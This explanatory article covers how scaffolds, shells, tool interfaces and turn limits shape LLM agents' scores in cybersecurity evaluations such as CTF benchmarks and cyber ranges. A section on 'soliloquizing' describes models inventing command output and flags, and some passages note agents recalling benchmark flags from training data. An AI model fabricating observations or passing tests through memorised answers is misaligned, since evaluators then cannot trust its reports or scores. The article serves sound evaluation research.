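# Tool interfaces and turn budgets for language-model agents in security evaluations

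## What happens when a language model is given a security task?

A security evaluation tests how well a language model can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. Policymakers and AI companies want to know how much a model could help an attacker, and security teams want to know what work it could do for them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked these abilities since 2023. It started by probing models in a chat and then moved on to tasks that require the model to act on a computer, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

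A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot act on a computer by itself. Developers measure this text in tokens, which are often short words or pieces of longer ones. The most tokens a model can take in at one call is its context window. The software around the model, called the scaffold (or "harness" in many papers), sends it prompts, runs the commands it writes, returns the results and stops it at a limit. The model and scaffold together make up the agent. A score from a security evaluation is therefore always the score of an agent, and how much of it is due to the model is a separate question.

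### The tasks

Most research on scaffolds uses capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks. Each task hides a secret string, the flag, behind a security weakness, and whoever produces the string has solved it. Competitions have long used CTFs to teach and measure security skills. The tasks cover cryptography, web security, forensics, reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code) and exploiting faulty programs.

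*InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023) packaged 100 tasks from the school competition picoCTF as InterCode-CTF. Each task has an instruction, some files and a hidden flag. Later users often run fewer than 100 tasks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) dropped ten, most of them because a picoCTF server had closed. Inspect Evals' ready-to-run version, *InterCode*, leaves out tasks that need the internet.

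*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collects 40 harder, professional-level tasks from four competitions held between 2022 and 2024. It measures a task's difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve it in the competition, which ranges from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes.

A penetration test is an authorised attack on a working system, which the owner commissions to learn what to repair. The tester normally has no planted string to find. They explore the system, try whatever looks weak and list their findings. Zhang and colleagues name penetration testing as a defensive use for agents like theirs.

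A cyber range is a simulated network in which an agent must complete a chain of steps across several machines. AISI built its ranges because even an expert-level CTF tests skills in isolation, while a real attack can involve dozens of linked steps over hours, days or weeks. One range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human about 20 hours. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm, so it is an easier target than many real networks.

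### Who does what

A run is one attempt at a task. It begins when the scaffold starts a container (a sealed-off Linux system that the evaluator can delete and recreate) and copies the task's files into it. Yang and colleagues consider containers crucial for CTFs because some commands an agent needs could irreversibly damage a real machine. After copying the files, the scaffold builds the opening prompt. In the copy of InterCode-CTF that Wei and colleagues used, one file holds the task description and the flag. The model receives only the description, and the flag stays with the evaluator.

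The model works in a loop. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study of 6,390 runs on CTF tasks, describes the messages in this loop. A system message gives the model its role and context, and a user message states the task. The model replies with an assistant message of up to three parts: hidden reasoning, plain-text commentary, and a tool call, which is a structured request to run a tool. AISI's agent had five tools. Two ran Bash commands and Python code, two translated compiled programs back into readable code, and one submitted a flag. The scaffold runs the tool the model named, adds the output to the conversation and calls the model again. The output is called the observation, and one cycle of call, action and result is called a turn.

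Other scaffolds use simpler interfaces. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks* (2026) describes InterCode's original two functions, one to run a Bash command and one to submit a flag. In Cybench, the model ends its response with a line marked "Command:" or "Answer:" instead of making a structured call, and the scaffold passes the text after the label to Bash or the evaluator, respectively.

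Zhang and colleagues write each turn as three operations:

```
r_t, a_t = Act(m_t)
s_t, o_t = Execute(s_(t-1), a_t)
m_(t+1)  = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t)
```

The memory *m* is the text that the scaffold sends to the model, *r* is the model's whole response, *a* is the action inside it, *s* is the state of the machine and *o* is the observation. Only the first line involves the model, and *s* is not one of the model's inputs. A file may sit on the disk for the whole run, but the model has no evidence of it unless the prompt or an observation mentions it. Yang and colleagues formalize this by defining interactive coding as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of an agent acting on incomplete evidence about its surroundings.

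The scaffold also has to cope with responses that do not fit the pattern. A model sometimes writes that it is going to call a tool and then doesn't call it. In Inspect, AISI's open-source evaluation software, the scaffold then inserts a message that asks the model to continue or submit, as AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains. (ReAct, from "reasoning" and "acting", is the usual name for this kind of loop.)

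The scaffold also enforces limits. An example for InterCode-CTF in AISI's *Setting limits* allows 120 seconds for each Bash command and about 500,000 tokens for each run. The scaffold checks the token count whenever it calls the model. A command that runs too long doesn't necessarily end the run. In their own experiments for *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) cut off tool calls after 180 seconds and returned an error, and the model could then take its next turn.

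### A practice task in five turns

The easiest InterCode-CTF tasks require little more than looking around a file system. In an invented example, the scaffold starts a container on a training server and puts a small folder in it. The system message contains the information that the model is playing a CTF on an Ubuntu machine, that it works through Bash commands, and that flags have the form `picoCTF{...}`. The task message contains the instruction to find the flag in the folder and submit it. At the first call, the context holds these two messages and a description of two tools, `bash` and `submit`.

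In turn 1 the model writes a short comment and calls `bash` with the command `ls`, which lists the contents of the folder. The scaffold runs the command and gets back two names, `readme.txt` and `notes`. It then adds the comment, the command and the names to the context.

In turn 2 the command is `cat readme.txt`, which prints the file. The observation is one sentence: the flag is somewhere in the notes.

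In turn 3, the model writes `cat notes`, but `notes` is a folder and `cat` prints only files, so the observation is an error message. The message enters the context like any other output, and from it the model can learn that `notes` is a folder. Yang and colleagues built InterCode around this sort of recovery. A model that has to write its whole solution in one attempt has no chance to correct its mistakes, even typos.

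In turn 4 the model writes `grep -r picoCTF notes`, which searches every file in the `notes` folder for "picoCTF". The observation is a file name followed by `picoCTF{read_the_notes}`.

In turn 5 the model calls `submit` with that string. The scaffold compares it with the stored flag, finds a match and ends the run.

By the fifth call, the context held the two opening messages, four comments, four commands and four observations. The model had no other record of the earlier turns. In AISI's transcript study, the context also left out hidden reasoning from earlier turns, so a plan from turn 2 would have been available in turn 3 only if the model had also put it in its commentary. Cybench's standard agent keeps only the opening prompt and the last three responses with their observations. On the practice task, the listing from turn 1 would therefore have dropped out before turn 5, though this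 would do no harm in a run this short.

Each command in the example finishes at once, but many security programs stay open and wait for input. To use them, an agent needs a session that lasts from one turn to the next.

### The loop as an algorithm

Wei and colleagues write the whole procedure as two nested loops. In slightly simplified form:

```
solved ← false
j ← 0
while not solved and j < k:          # outer loop: runs
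    context ← opening messages
    i ← 0
    while not solved and i < N:      # inner loop: turns
        action ← model(context)
        observation ← result of running action
        solved ← check for the flag
        context ← context + action + observation
        i ← i + 1
    j ← j + 1
```

The inner limit *N* is the maximum number of turns in a run, and the outer limit *k* is the maximum number of runs the agent can make at the task. With *N* = 20 and *k* = 10, an agent can take up to 200 turns, but no more than 20 before its context resets to the opening messages. A second run at the practice task would therefore have to begin with something like `ls` again. To measure how much repetition helps, evaluators usually complete a fixed number of runs, whether or not any succeed, and report pass@*k*, the estimated probability that at least one of *k* independent runs solves the task.

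Even in the practice task, the turn limit and the scoring rule can together determine whether a run succeeds. If *N* is 4, the run fails because the flag has appeared in an observation but the model has no turn left to submit it. Cybench would count the same run, with identical text from the model, as a success because its evaluator also accepts a flag that appears in a command's output.

The outer loop makes sense only if the evaluator can reset the environment to its starting point, as with a container. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords can't be reset, so Wei and colleagues set *k* = 1 for such environments, which they call "stateful". McFadyen and colleagues use the same word for any task whose environment keeps its state from one turn to the next, so they class CTFs as stateful, even those that an evaluator can restart at will.

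In practice, *N* is often one of several limits, or is not set at all. AISI's transcript study had no turn limit. A run ended when the model submitted the correct flag, exceeded its context window, or used 2.5 million tokens. A scaffold can keep a long run within the context window by compaction, which replaces earlier turns with a summary. A budget can be set in turns, tokens, time or money, and the choice affects what an agent can do.

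Other terms also have more than one meaning. Papers call a turn a step, a round or an iteration, while the 32 "steps" of The Last Ones are stages of the attack, each of which may take many turns. In AISI's transcript study an "attempt" is a run, but in Inspect the `attempts` setting limits how many answers the model may submit within one run. This confusion has caused at least one mistake. According to Inspect Evals' *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)*, the code for that set of security tasks passed its turn limit to `attempts`, and so limited submissions instead, until the maintainers corrected it in May 2026.

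### How evaluators score a run

For a CTF, the evaluator compares the submitted flag with the correct one and scores 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. A run that reaches the right file but garbles the flag therefore gets the same score as a run that never got started.

Evaluators allow different numbers of submissions. In Cybench, the first submission ends the run. Inspect also allows one by default, but the evaluator can raise the limit. AISI's transcript study set no limit, so the only penalty for a wrong submission was the tokens it used.

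A correct flag is good evidence that the agent reached the end of the task, but weak evidence of how it got there. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag? (2026)* raises this problem for training data, because developers train new agents on runs that end in a correct flag without anyone examining how the agent got it. The problem also matters in evaluations if an agent can get the flag through a lucky guess or a shortcut that the task's author did not foresee.

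To give partial credit, Cybench (Zhang et al.) breaks each task into subtasks, which are short questions with fixed answers, such as which file contains the login details. The last subtask always asks for the flag. The paper reports three measures: whether the agent finds the flag without any subtasks, whether it finds the flag after working through them, and what fraction of the subtasks it answers correctly. An agent that answers four of five subtasks correctly scores 0.8 on the last measure, even if it misses the flag. The subtasks also give the agent hints about what to look for next, so results with and without them are not interchangeable.

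On a range, the checkpoints are part of the attack itself. McFadyen and colleagues describe The Last Ones as 32 steps in nine milestones in their appendix, but refer to 32 milestones in their main text. They score a run by how far along the chain it gets. AISI reports both the average number of steps completed and the number of runs that reach the end. Both are useful because two runs average 16 steps whether each stops halfway or one completes all 32 and the other completes none.

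A penetration test has no such list of steps. The agent reports findings, and somebody has to validate each one, usually by reproducing the weakness on the system. The score might weigh the number of confirmed findings, perhaps counting serious ones more, against the number of false alarms. This takes more labour and judgement than comparing strings. On a real system, nobody knows how many weaknesses there are, so the evaluator also can't calculate what fraction the agent found.

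## How does an agent keep a shell open and use programs that wait for input?

A shell is a program that reads and runs commands, and most of these evaluations use Bash. A running shell holds some information, mainly its working directory and variables, that is lost when it exits, although files stay on the disk. The scaffold's developer therefore has to decide whether the model gets a new shell for each command or keeps one throughout the run. A persistent shell stays open between turns and keeps its directory, variables and running programs.

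Two commands show the difference. Suppose the practice task's files are in `/task`. In one turn the model writes `cd notes`, which moves the shell into the `notes` directory. In the next turn it writes `pwd`, which prints the shell's current directory.

| Design | Observation after `cd notes` | Observation after `pwd` |
|---|---|---|
| New process for each command | nothing | `/task` |
| Persistent shell | nothing | `/task/notes` |
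| Terminal with keystrokes | a screen, usually with the new directory in the prompt | a screen that includes `/task/notes` |

### A new process for each command

In the simplest design, the scaffold starts a new copy of Bash in `/task` for each command, waits for it to exit and returns whatever it printed. The command `cd notes` succeeds and prints nothing, so the model has no sign that its next command will run in `/task` rather than `notes`. If it then runs `cat hint.txt` to read a file in `notes`, it gets an error and may wrongly conclude that the file doesn't exist. It can avoid this by joining the two commands, as in `cd notes && cat hint.txt`, or by using the full path every time.

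Inspect's `bash()` tool works this way, according to UK AISI's *Standard Tools*. The agent loses only the shell's own state. Files stay in the container, and a program the model detached from the shell keeps running after the shell exits. Inspect also has a `code_execution()` tool, which runs Python on the model provider's servers and doesn't keep files between calls.

One-off processes have advantages. On PyPI, the public index of Python packages, mini-swe-agent's developers explain that because each command is independent, moving the agent's commands into a container only requires replacing one function call (`subprocess.run`) with another (`docker exec`), and running many agents at once is easy. They recommend their deliberately small agent as a baseline for comparing models because it puts the model, not the scaffold, at the centre. Using a fresh shell for each command also limits the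 damage from a mistake, because if a command changes a setting that later commands depend on, the change ends with that shell.

### A shell that stays open

With a persistent shell, the scaffold starts Bash once, keeps its input and output open, and sends every command to that process. Inspect offers this as `bash_session()`, which keeps the prompt, directory and variables between calls.

*Orchestral AI* (2026), which describes a framework for building agents, gives an example of a shell that keeps its state between calls. One call sets `DATA_PATH` to `/data/experiment1`, and a later call prints that value. If the later call ran in a new process, the variable would be empty. The paper argues that models have learned from records of people at a command line, so a session that behaves as it does for people should suit them. This is plausible, but the paper supports it by argument rather than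 measurement.

A persistent shell is more useful for programs that keep running than for reusing saved files. With one-off processes, the model normally sees a program's output only after the program has ended, which is too late to provide any input the program requested. Anthropic's *Bash tool* illustrates persistence with a script that the model writes in one step and runs in the next, but the script is a file and would still be there for a new shell.

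The price of an open shell is that the scaffold can no longer tell when a command has finished. A one-off process exits, but a persistent shell just goes quiet, and it might also go quiet in the middle of a calculation. One solution is to make the shell print a marker, which is a string that real output is unlikely to contain. For the change of directory, the scaffold could send:

```
cd notes; echo "END-4821 $?"
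```

Bash runs `cd notes`, then prints `END-4821` and the command's exit code, which is 0 if the command succeeded. The scaffold reads the output until it reaches the marker, removes the marker and passes the rest to the model.

slhck.info's *terminalcp improvements* (2026), a developer's account of changes to a terminal tool, describes what this saves. One tool call now does the work of three, which used to send the command, wait, and fetch the output. The tool also returns only the new command's output, where the agent previously fetched the whole history of the session each time it checked for a result.

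A marker works only if there is a shell to print it. The developer notes that it fails for `exit`, `logout` and anything else that ends or replaces the shell. It also fails inside other programs. If the model writes `python3`, which opens an interactive Python session, Bash will not reach the `echo` until Python exits, and Python will not exit until it is told to. The scaffold therefore waits for a marker that can't arrive.

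Alternatively, a tool can use a timer to decide when to return output. OpenHands' *agent interactive terminal*, part of the documentation for a set of agent-building tools, describes a shell tool that returns its output once the terminal has stopped changing for a set time. In the example, the agent starts Python, gets the current time from it and exits Python, all in one terminal session. Inspect's `bash_session()` waits up to 30 seconds for output by default and returns an empty string if there is none, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.tool*. The model may need several calls to collect all of one command's output.

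A timer works with any program, but a silent program may not have finished its output. A timer that is too short gives the model only part of the answer, while one that is too long delays every quick command in an interactive program. The delay can be small. In slhck.info's tool, a command that paused for two seconds inside an interactive Python session returned after about 2.7 seconds. A scaffold can also combine the methods, using a marker for ordinary commands and a timer for everything else. SWE-agent's *SWE-ReX*, a package that runs commands for agents, detects when a command has finished, returns its output and exit code, and also supports interactive programs such as the debugger gdb.

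### A terminal driven by keystrokes

An agent needs a terminal to use programs that do more than read and print lines of text, such as text editors, which redraw the whole screen, and menus that respond only to arrow keys. The terminal is the layer that turns key presses into input and arranges output on a screen.

Terminal-Bench is a benchmark of command-line tasks, and its developers built an agent called Terminus. Terminal-Bench's *Terminus* (2025) explains that the agent's only tool is a session in tmux, a program that keeps terminals open in the background and lets other programs type into them and copy their screens. Terminus can scroll, move through menus and open further shells. To write a file, it can use an `echo` command or open an editor such as vim.

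*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), a study that includes Terminus among its agents, reproduces the prompt. The model specifies what to type and how many seconds to wait before looking at the result. For the change of directory, it would write:

```
{"keystrokes": "cd notes\n", "wait": 0.1}
```

The `\n` stands for the Enter key. The scaffold types the characters exactly as the model wrote them, so if the model leaves out the `\n`, the command stays at the prompt and doesn't run. After a tenth of a second, the scaffold sends the model either the terminal's visible screen or the new lines since the last observation. If a command is still running, the model can send empty keystrokes with a further wait to get an updated copy.

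In this design, the model chooses how long to wait. It can allow a fraction of a second for `ls` and a minute for a slow program, which a single fixed timer cannot do. A bad guess wastes a turn if the wait is too short, or time if it is too long.

Terminal-Bench's developers wanted a way to compare models, and they considered commercial agents unsuitable. Some of those agents ask a user for permission before they act, and some work only with one company's models. Many also run inside the environment they control, so they may fail to install if a task deliberately includes a broken network or faulty packages. Terminus runs outside the container and connects to it, so it can work on a damaged system. Harbor's *Terminus-2* describes a newer version that keeps the single terminal tool.

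When it was released, Terminus came second on Terminal-Bench, behind Claude Code, so an agent can do well with keystrokes alone. But the ranking isn't evidence that a terminal is better than a persistent shell, because the ranked agents also differ in many other ways.

### Working on a second machine

In a penetration test, the agent usually works on one machine and examines another. It often connects to the second machine over SSH, a protocol for logging in to a remote machine and running commands there.

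With one-off processes, each remote command needs its own login. The model writes, for example, `ssh student@training-server 'ls notes'`, and the remote shell closes after listing the folder. A change of directory on the remote machine therefore also doesn't carry over to the next command. With a persistent shell, the model logs in once, and everything it types afterwards goes to the remote machine until it logs out. This is more convenient, but `ls` now lists either local or remote files, depending on whether the login worked and is still open.

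SSH may also ask for a password, which the scaffold has to send to the already running program. Inspect's `bash_session()` can send any text to the session, and UK AISI gives replying to a password prompt as an example.

Gioacchini, Mellia and colleagues (2024), in *AutoPenBench*, took a different approach. Their benchmark has 33 penetration-testing tasks. The agent works from a container with Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with a large set of security tools. At least one other container holds the vulnerable system, and a virtual network connects the two. The agent has three standard tools:

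- one submits the final answer;
- one opens an SSH connection, for which the model supplies the host, port and login details;
- one runs a Bash command in an interactive shell on whichever machine the model names by its IP address.

For some tasks, the scaffold adds a tool that writes a script on the Kali machine.

Because each command includes an address, the model doesn't have to infer where the command will run from a prompt it may have seen ten turns ago. In exchange, it has more fields to fill in correctly. Gioacchini and colleagues required the model's output to follow a fixed JSON structure, which they report greatly reduced errors in reading its responses, but did not eliminate them for every model. On one simple task, GPT-4o succeeded in all five runs, while a smaller model, which the paper lists as gpt-4-mini, failed in all five, mainly because its output did not fit the structure.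 The smaller model still completed 55% of the intermediate steps on average, so a good part of its failure came from the interface.

In the main experiment, GPT-4o had up to 30 steps for each of the 22 basic tasks and up to 60 for each of the 11 based on publicly known vulnerabilities. It solved 21% of all tasks on its own, including only one of the vulnerability-based tasks. When a person divided the work into smaller tasks and gave them to the agent one at a time, it solved 64%. Much stronger models have since appeared, so these percentages are mainly of historical interest.

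The agent logged in to the target over SSH in all five access-control tasks but solved only one. In the other four, it missed the misconfiguration or could not exploit it, so the connection was evidently not what held it back. Gioacchini and colleagues did not run the same tasks with a different interface, so it is unclear whether a plain persistent shell would have worked as well.

### Waiting programs, timeouts and lost connections

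Each design has its own ways to fail, and several of them can look like failures of the model.

Suppose a program displays `Overwrite file? (y/n)` and waits for input. With a one-off process, the model can't answer because it hasn't seen the question, so the scaffold stops the program when the time limit is reached. A persistent shell that relies on a marker has the same problem. With a timer or a terminal, the model receives the question as an observation and can type `y` in its next turn.

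A model limited to one-off processes can still use some programs that wait for input. If the required input is known in advance, the model can supply it with the command, as in `echo y | program`. If the input depends on the program's output, as with a practice server that sets a new sum each time, the model can write a short Python script that reads the sum, calculates the answer and sends it. But the model has to plan the whole exchange before seeing any of it, and if the server behaves unexpectedly, it has to revise the script and start again.

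Long jobs can outlast a timeout, after which the scaffold gives up on the command. A waiting time is less strict, because when it runs out the scaffold reports the output so far and the program continues. UK AISI's examples for Inspect set a timeout of 180 seconds on shell commands. In AutoPenBench, the agent's method of scanning the network took about an hour, 20 times as long.

A timeout does more harm in a persistent shell than in a one-off process. Anthropic advises developers to kill a stuck shell and every program it started, then restart the session. The restart resets the working directory and clears the shell's variables. If the observation doesn't mention this, the model is likely to continue as if it were still in `notes`. Inspect's `bash_session()` lets the model restart the shell itself, and when it does, it at least has a record of the restart.

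Inspect's `bash()` has a `background` option for slow jobs that need no interaction. The option only adds advice to the tool description that the model receives, and doesn't change how commands run. The advice is to detach a long job from the shell, send its output to a file, note the process ID, and check on the job in later turns. Each check happens in a new shell, but the job can keep running because it no longer depends on the shell that started it. UK AISI recommends `bash_session()` instead for long-running programs that the model needs to interrupt or send input to.

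Checking on a job uses up turns. If a command ran silently for an hour in a session that returned after every 30 seconds of silence, the model would need 120 calls just to wait for it. A detached job wastes fewer turns because the model can do other work while it runs.

In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of timeout length as one of several settings they changed one at a time. Their agent had up to five runs at each of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, and it solved 81 with a five-minute timeout and 78 with a 10-second timeout. The difference is small, especially as the same agent could solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. Most commands in school-level tasks finish quickly, so the result can't be applied to penetration tests, where one scan may take longer than all the commands in a typical CTF run.

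Leftover output is a less obvious problem. If the scaffold returns before a command has finished printing, the remaining lines arrive later, possibly in the observation for the next command. A model that has just typed `ls` may mistake the end of an earlier program's output for a list of files. Using a different marker for each command helps the scaffold separate their outputs. In a terminal, old and new text can appear on the same screen, and the model has to tell them apart. The problem gets worse if two agents type into one session, so Inspect lets evaluators give each agent its own shell, according to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.util*.

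If the SSH login from the workstation to the target drops, the session usually falls back to the workstation, and the next command runs there. The shell prompt normally includes the machine's name, so a model that receives the screen output may detect the change, unless the scaffold strips prompts from it. With AutoPenBench's interface, the command still includes the target's address, so it should produce an error instead of running on the wrong machine.

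The connection between the scaffold and the workstation can also drop. OpenAI warns developers who connect their own environments to its agents that a disconnection can make a tool call fail even though the turn completes, and that reconnecting doesn't restart a command the disconnection killed. It advises them to check both the tool results and the agent's final response. The same advice applies to evaluations, because someone looking only at the final score would mistake a network fault for a task the model couldn't solve.

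### EnIGMA's tools for interactive programs

Debuggers and connection tools are particularly common interactive programs in CTFs. A debugger runs another program and lets the user pause it and look at its memory. A connection tool exchanges messages with the task's server. *EnIGMA* (Abramovich, Udeshi and colleagues, ICML 2025) presents an agent built around such programs and describes it as the first to let language models use them. The agent extends SWE-agent, an existing agent for software engineering, with what the paper calls Interactive Agent Tools.

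The debugger tool is based on gdb. Princeton NLP's documentation lists simple commands to start and stop a program, step through it and add a breakpoint (a place where the program should pause). The developers compare these commands to the buttons in a graphical debugger. Another command passes any other instruction directly to gdb, so the model isn't limited to the simple commands.

When debugging a practice program in gdb, for example, the model might set a breakpoint in one turn, run the program in the next, and inspect a variable once the program pauses. The variable's value can determine where the model sets the next breakpoint. If each command ran in a new process, gdb would close after every turn and the program would have to restart. The model could give gdb a list of commands to run, but it would have to choose them all before seeing any results.

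The server tool likewise keeps a network connection open while the model reads a message and decides how to reply.

EnIGMA also keeps the main shell available while one of these programs is open. In an ordinary persistent shell, a debugger takes over the session until it closes. With EnIGMA, the model can leave the debugger paused, run a calculation in the main shell and return to the debugger. Terminus can do something similar by opening a second shell in tmux, but it has to manage both shells itself.

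Abramovich and colleagues tested the agent on 390 challenges from four benchmarks and reported the best results at the time on three of them: NYU CTF, InterCode-CTF and Cybench. Turtayev and colleagues report that it solved 72 of 100 tasks on InterCode-CTF. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, followed by GPT-4o, one of the researchers told NYU Tandon (2025), the engineering school where several of them work. The models date from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do with the same tools.

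NYU Tandon also states that EnIGMA solved more than three times as many challenges as previous agents, but the ratio is lower on InterCode-CTF when the comparison is with GPT-4, which solved 40 of 100 tasks in the benchmark's original study. EnIGMA solved 72, or 1.8 times as many. A ratio above three must come from harder benchmarks, where earlier agents solved very little, or from a comparison with different earlier agents.

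The researchers also ran an ablation, a test in which they removed the tools to see how much they contributed. The agent did worse without them, according to the documentation, and Abramovich and colleagues call the improvement from their new tools and interfaces substantial. This is better evidence than a comparison with other people's agents, which also differ in their prompts and models. But the ablation removed several features at once. The tools keep a program open, give the model simpler commands for it and leave the main shell free, and any of these could account for much of the gain.

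### When the model invents the observation

Abramovich and colleagues noticed a behaviour in EnIGMA's runs that they named "soliloquizing", in which the model writes an observation itself without interacting with the environment.

In a soliloquy, the model keeps writing after the command. On the practice task, a single response might contain `ls`, an invented list of files, `cat flag.txt`, an invented flag, and a request to submit that flag. No command would have run.

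A likely reason is that a language model continues text, and in its training text, a command is usually followed by its output. The words alone don't show whether the output came from running the command. If the scaffold adds the whole response to the context, the invented file list is still there at the next call, next to any real output, and the model may plan around files that don't exist.

Developers can make this less likely by ending the model's response after one complete command, or by discarding anything that follows it. Structured tool calls help because they keep the model's text and the tool's results in separate messages. An evaluator can then check a log for text that looks like command output but has no matching tool result.

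An invented flag is normally wrong, so a soliloquy usually wastes a submission or a turn. But if the task's solution was in the model's training data, the model could "find" the correct flag in an invented session and score a success without touching the environment. Abramovich and colleagues studied this kind of leakage in the same paper and developed ways to measure it.

As a simple check, Turtayev and colleagues asked their agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, and it got nine right. Seven of these took only one or two turns, which the researchers took as a sign that the tasks were easy. They remained suspicious of other results. In one case, the agent had used a web address from a different InterCode-CTF task and found that task's flag. They concluded that the training data probably included part of the benchmark, though they could not confirm it.

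### Does an open session improve scores?

Unlike EnIGMA's developers, Turtayev and colleagues prohibited interactive tools, including text editors such as vim and nano, to reduce complexity and make the agent more reliable. Their agents edited files with ordinary commands instead and, according to the researchers, adapted well. The best version solved 81 of 85 InterCode-CTF tasks, and the researchers concluded that agents can do well on this benchmark without interactive tools.

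Turtayev and colleagues tested the plain agent on only 85 of the 100 tasks, so its 95% is hard to compare directly with EnIGMA's 72 of 100. Even if all 72 of EnIGMA's successes were among those 85 tasks, its success rate would be 85%, still below the plain agent's. But the plain agent had up to five runs at each task, a different model for planning, and extra software that the researchers had installed in advance. Twelve of the 15 excluded tasks needed internet resources that were not available. If some of those involved exchanging messages with a server, the researchers removed the tasks on which EnIGMA's connection tool would have been most useful.

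Their conclusion is therefore convincing for school-level tasks that run on one machine, but weaker for tasks with a live server or a program the agent has to study while it runs. A model can often replace an interactive program with a script, but that takes more planning, and the plain agent's score doesn't measure how well the method would work on harder tasks.

Neither study isolates the effect of a persistent shell, and no known controlled test does. EnIGMA's ablation removed specialised tools. Turtayev and colleagues prohibited interactive programs while also giving the agent a longer history, more turns and more installed software, and they did not restore interactive programs in their later one-at-a-time tests.

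The missing experiment would be easy to run. Inspect contains both kinds of shell, and UK AISI uses InterCode-CTF as the example task for both. An evaluator could give one group of runs `bash()` and another `bash_session()`, with the same model, tasks, prompt and limits. Counting turns as well as flags would be useful, because a model without a persistent shell may still solve a task but take extra turns when a change of directory does not last. The difference would probably be small on simple file tasks, since `cd notes && ls` works in either shell. It should be larger on tasks that involve remote logins or debuggers, where a non-persistent shell loses more than the current directory between turns.

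## Is one shell enough, or do specialised tools help?

A shell lets the model use every program on the machine through a single tool. A scaffold can instead offer separate tools for particular jobs, as EnIGMA does for debugging, or actions that each run a series of commands. In the practice task, the flag is somewhere in the `notes` folder. The table shows how a model might search for it through each kind of interface (the second and third calls are invented).

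| Interface | What the model writes | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Shell | `grep -r picoCTF notes` | the program, its options and the order of the parts |
| Specialised tool | `search_files(text="picoCTF", folder="notes")` | two values |
| High-level action | `FindFlag()` | the decision to look for a flag |

In each successive row of the table, the model has less to write and fewer ways to make a mistake, because the scaffold's developer has made more of the decisions in advance.

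Now suppose the task's author had compressed the notes, so a plain text search finds nothing. In a shell, the model can write `zcat notes/*.gz | grep picoCTF`, which decompresses the files and searches the text. With only `search_files`, it can't find the flag. `FindFlag()` works only if its developer thought of compressed files. CTF authors try to surprise people, so an interface that covers only the expected cases is a handicap.

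### The case for a plain shell

Models learn to use the shell from their training data, and they can combine its commands in ways that no tool designer has to foresee. Turtayev and colleagues' plain agent used the shell this way and did well on school-level tasks.

Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best evidence for using a general agent on harder targets, although they went on to argue for more structure. In *Automated Penetration Testing with LLM Agents and Classical Planning*, they drew 120 targets at random from Vulhub, a public collection of containers that run vulnerable software. They measured progress by eleven milestones, which begin with listing the services on the target and include getting an interactive session on it. Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, got further with the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 than three systems designed for penetration testing.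 Nobody had adapted Claude Code for the job. It received a task description and the tools in a standard Kali Linux installation.

The three specialised systems ran o4-mini, an older OpenAI model, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. Wang and colleagues therefore changed one at a time. Claude Code with o4-mini did not get as far as confirming a specific weakness on any target. Neither did OpenInterpreter, another general agent, with Sonnet 4.5. PentestAgent, one of the specialised systems, did get past that point on some targets with o4-mini because it has a built-in search for published exploits, so specialised support did help the weaker model.

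The OpenInterpreter result is surprising, since that agent also runs whatever commands the model writes. Wang and colleagues report that both altered versions sometimes stopped to ask a person what to do next and also took redundant steps. The original combination monitored running commands, ended stalled ones and started new jobs while others were still running. Two agents can therefore offer the same shell and still get very different results from the same model, so describing a scaffold as "just a shell" leaves out details that can affect the results.

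### What happens when a tool disappears

Removing a tool is another way to find out what it contributes. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by an international network of AI safety institutes and other government bodies. UK AISI led the security part. The testers ran two openly released models, which the report calls Model E and Model F, on the 40 Cybench tasks and 79 of the InterCode-CTF tasks. Each model attempted each task ten times, normally with up to 2.5 million tokens per run.

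The standard agent could use Bash tools, a Python tool and a text editor. The testers removed the Bash tools in one variation and the Python tool in another. Bash and Python stayed installed in the container, so the model lost only its direct way of calling them. The prompt still listed the missing tool as available, which made the test harder than one using a scaffold that never had the tool.

Success rates fell slightly when either tool was removed. Model E's rate fell most without the Bash tools, while Model F's was about the same whichever tool was missing. In a statistical model covering all of the exercise's variations, removing either tool had no significant effect.

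The loss was small because the agents found workarounds. They ran Python from Bash when the Python tool was missing, and used standard-library modules in Python scripts to run Bash commands when the Bash tools were missing. They also used the text editor more, Model F nearly twice as often as before and Model E seven times as often. Sometimes they still called the removed tool.

These detours use extra tokens. On InterCode-CTF, removing the Python tool raised Model E's total by 604 million tokens and Model F's by 372 million. Seah and colleagues give these as 13-fold and 120-fold increases. The 120-fold figure is hard to believe because it implies that Model F averaged only about 4,000 tokens per run over its 790 baseline runs. Seah and colleagues also report that about 4% of Model F's runs on this benchmark reached the token limit, and those alone would put the average in the tens of thousands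 at least. The increase is probably real, but the multiples are not reliable enough to quote.

A larger set of tools also creates problems. Even with every tool available, the agents sometimes sent Python scripts to Bash or called tools by the wrong name. Model F called a nonexistent tool at least once in 33% of its runs, compared with 2% for Model E.

Tools also differ in how much of their output reaches the model. The scaffold truncated about 3% of Bash outputs for both models, but 7.4% of Python outputs for Model E and 1.7% for Model F. Seah and colleagues suggest that Model E's scripts printed more. If so, the same output limit constrained Model E more than Model F, and the Python tool was less useful to Model E than described.

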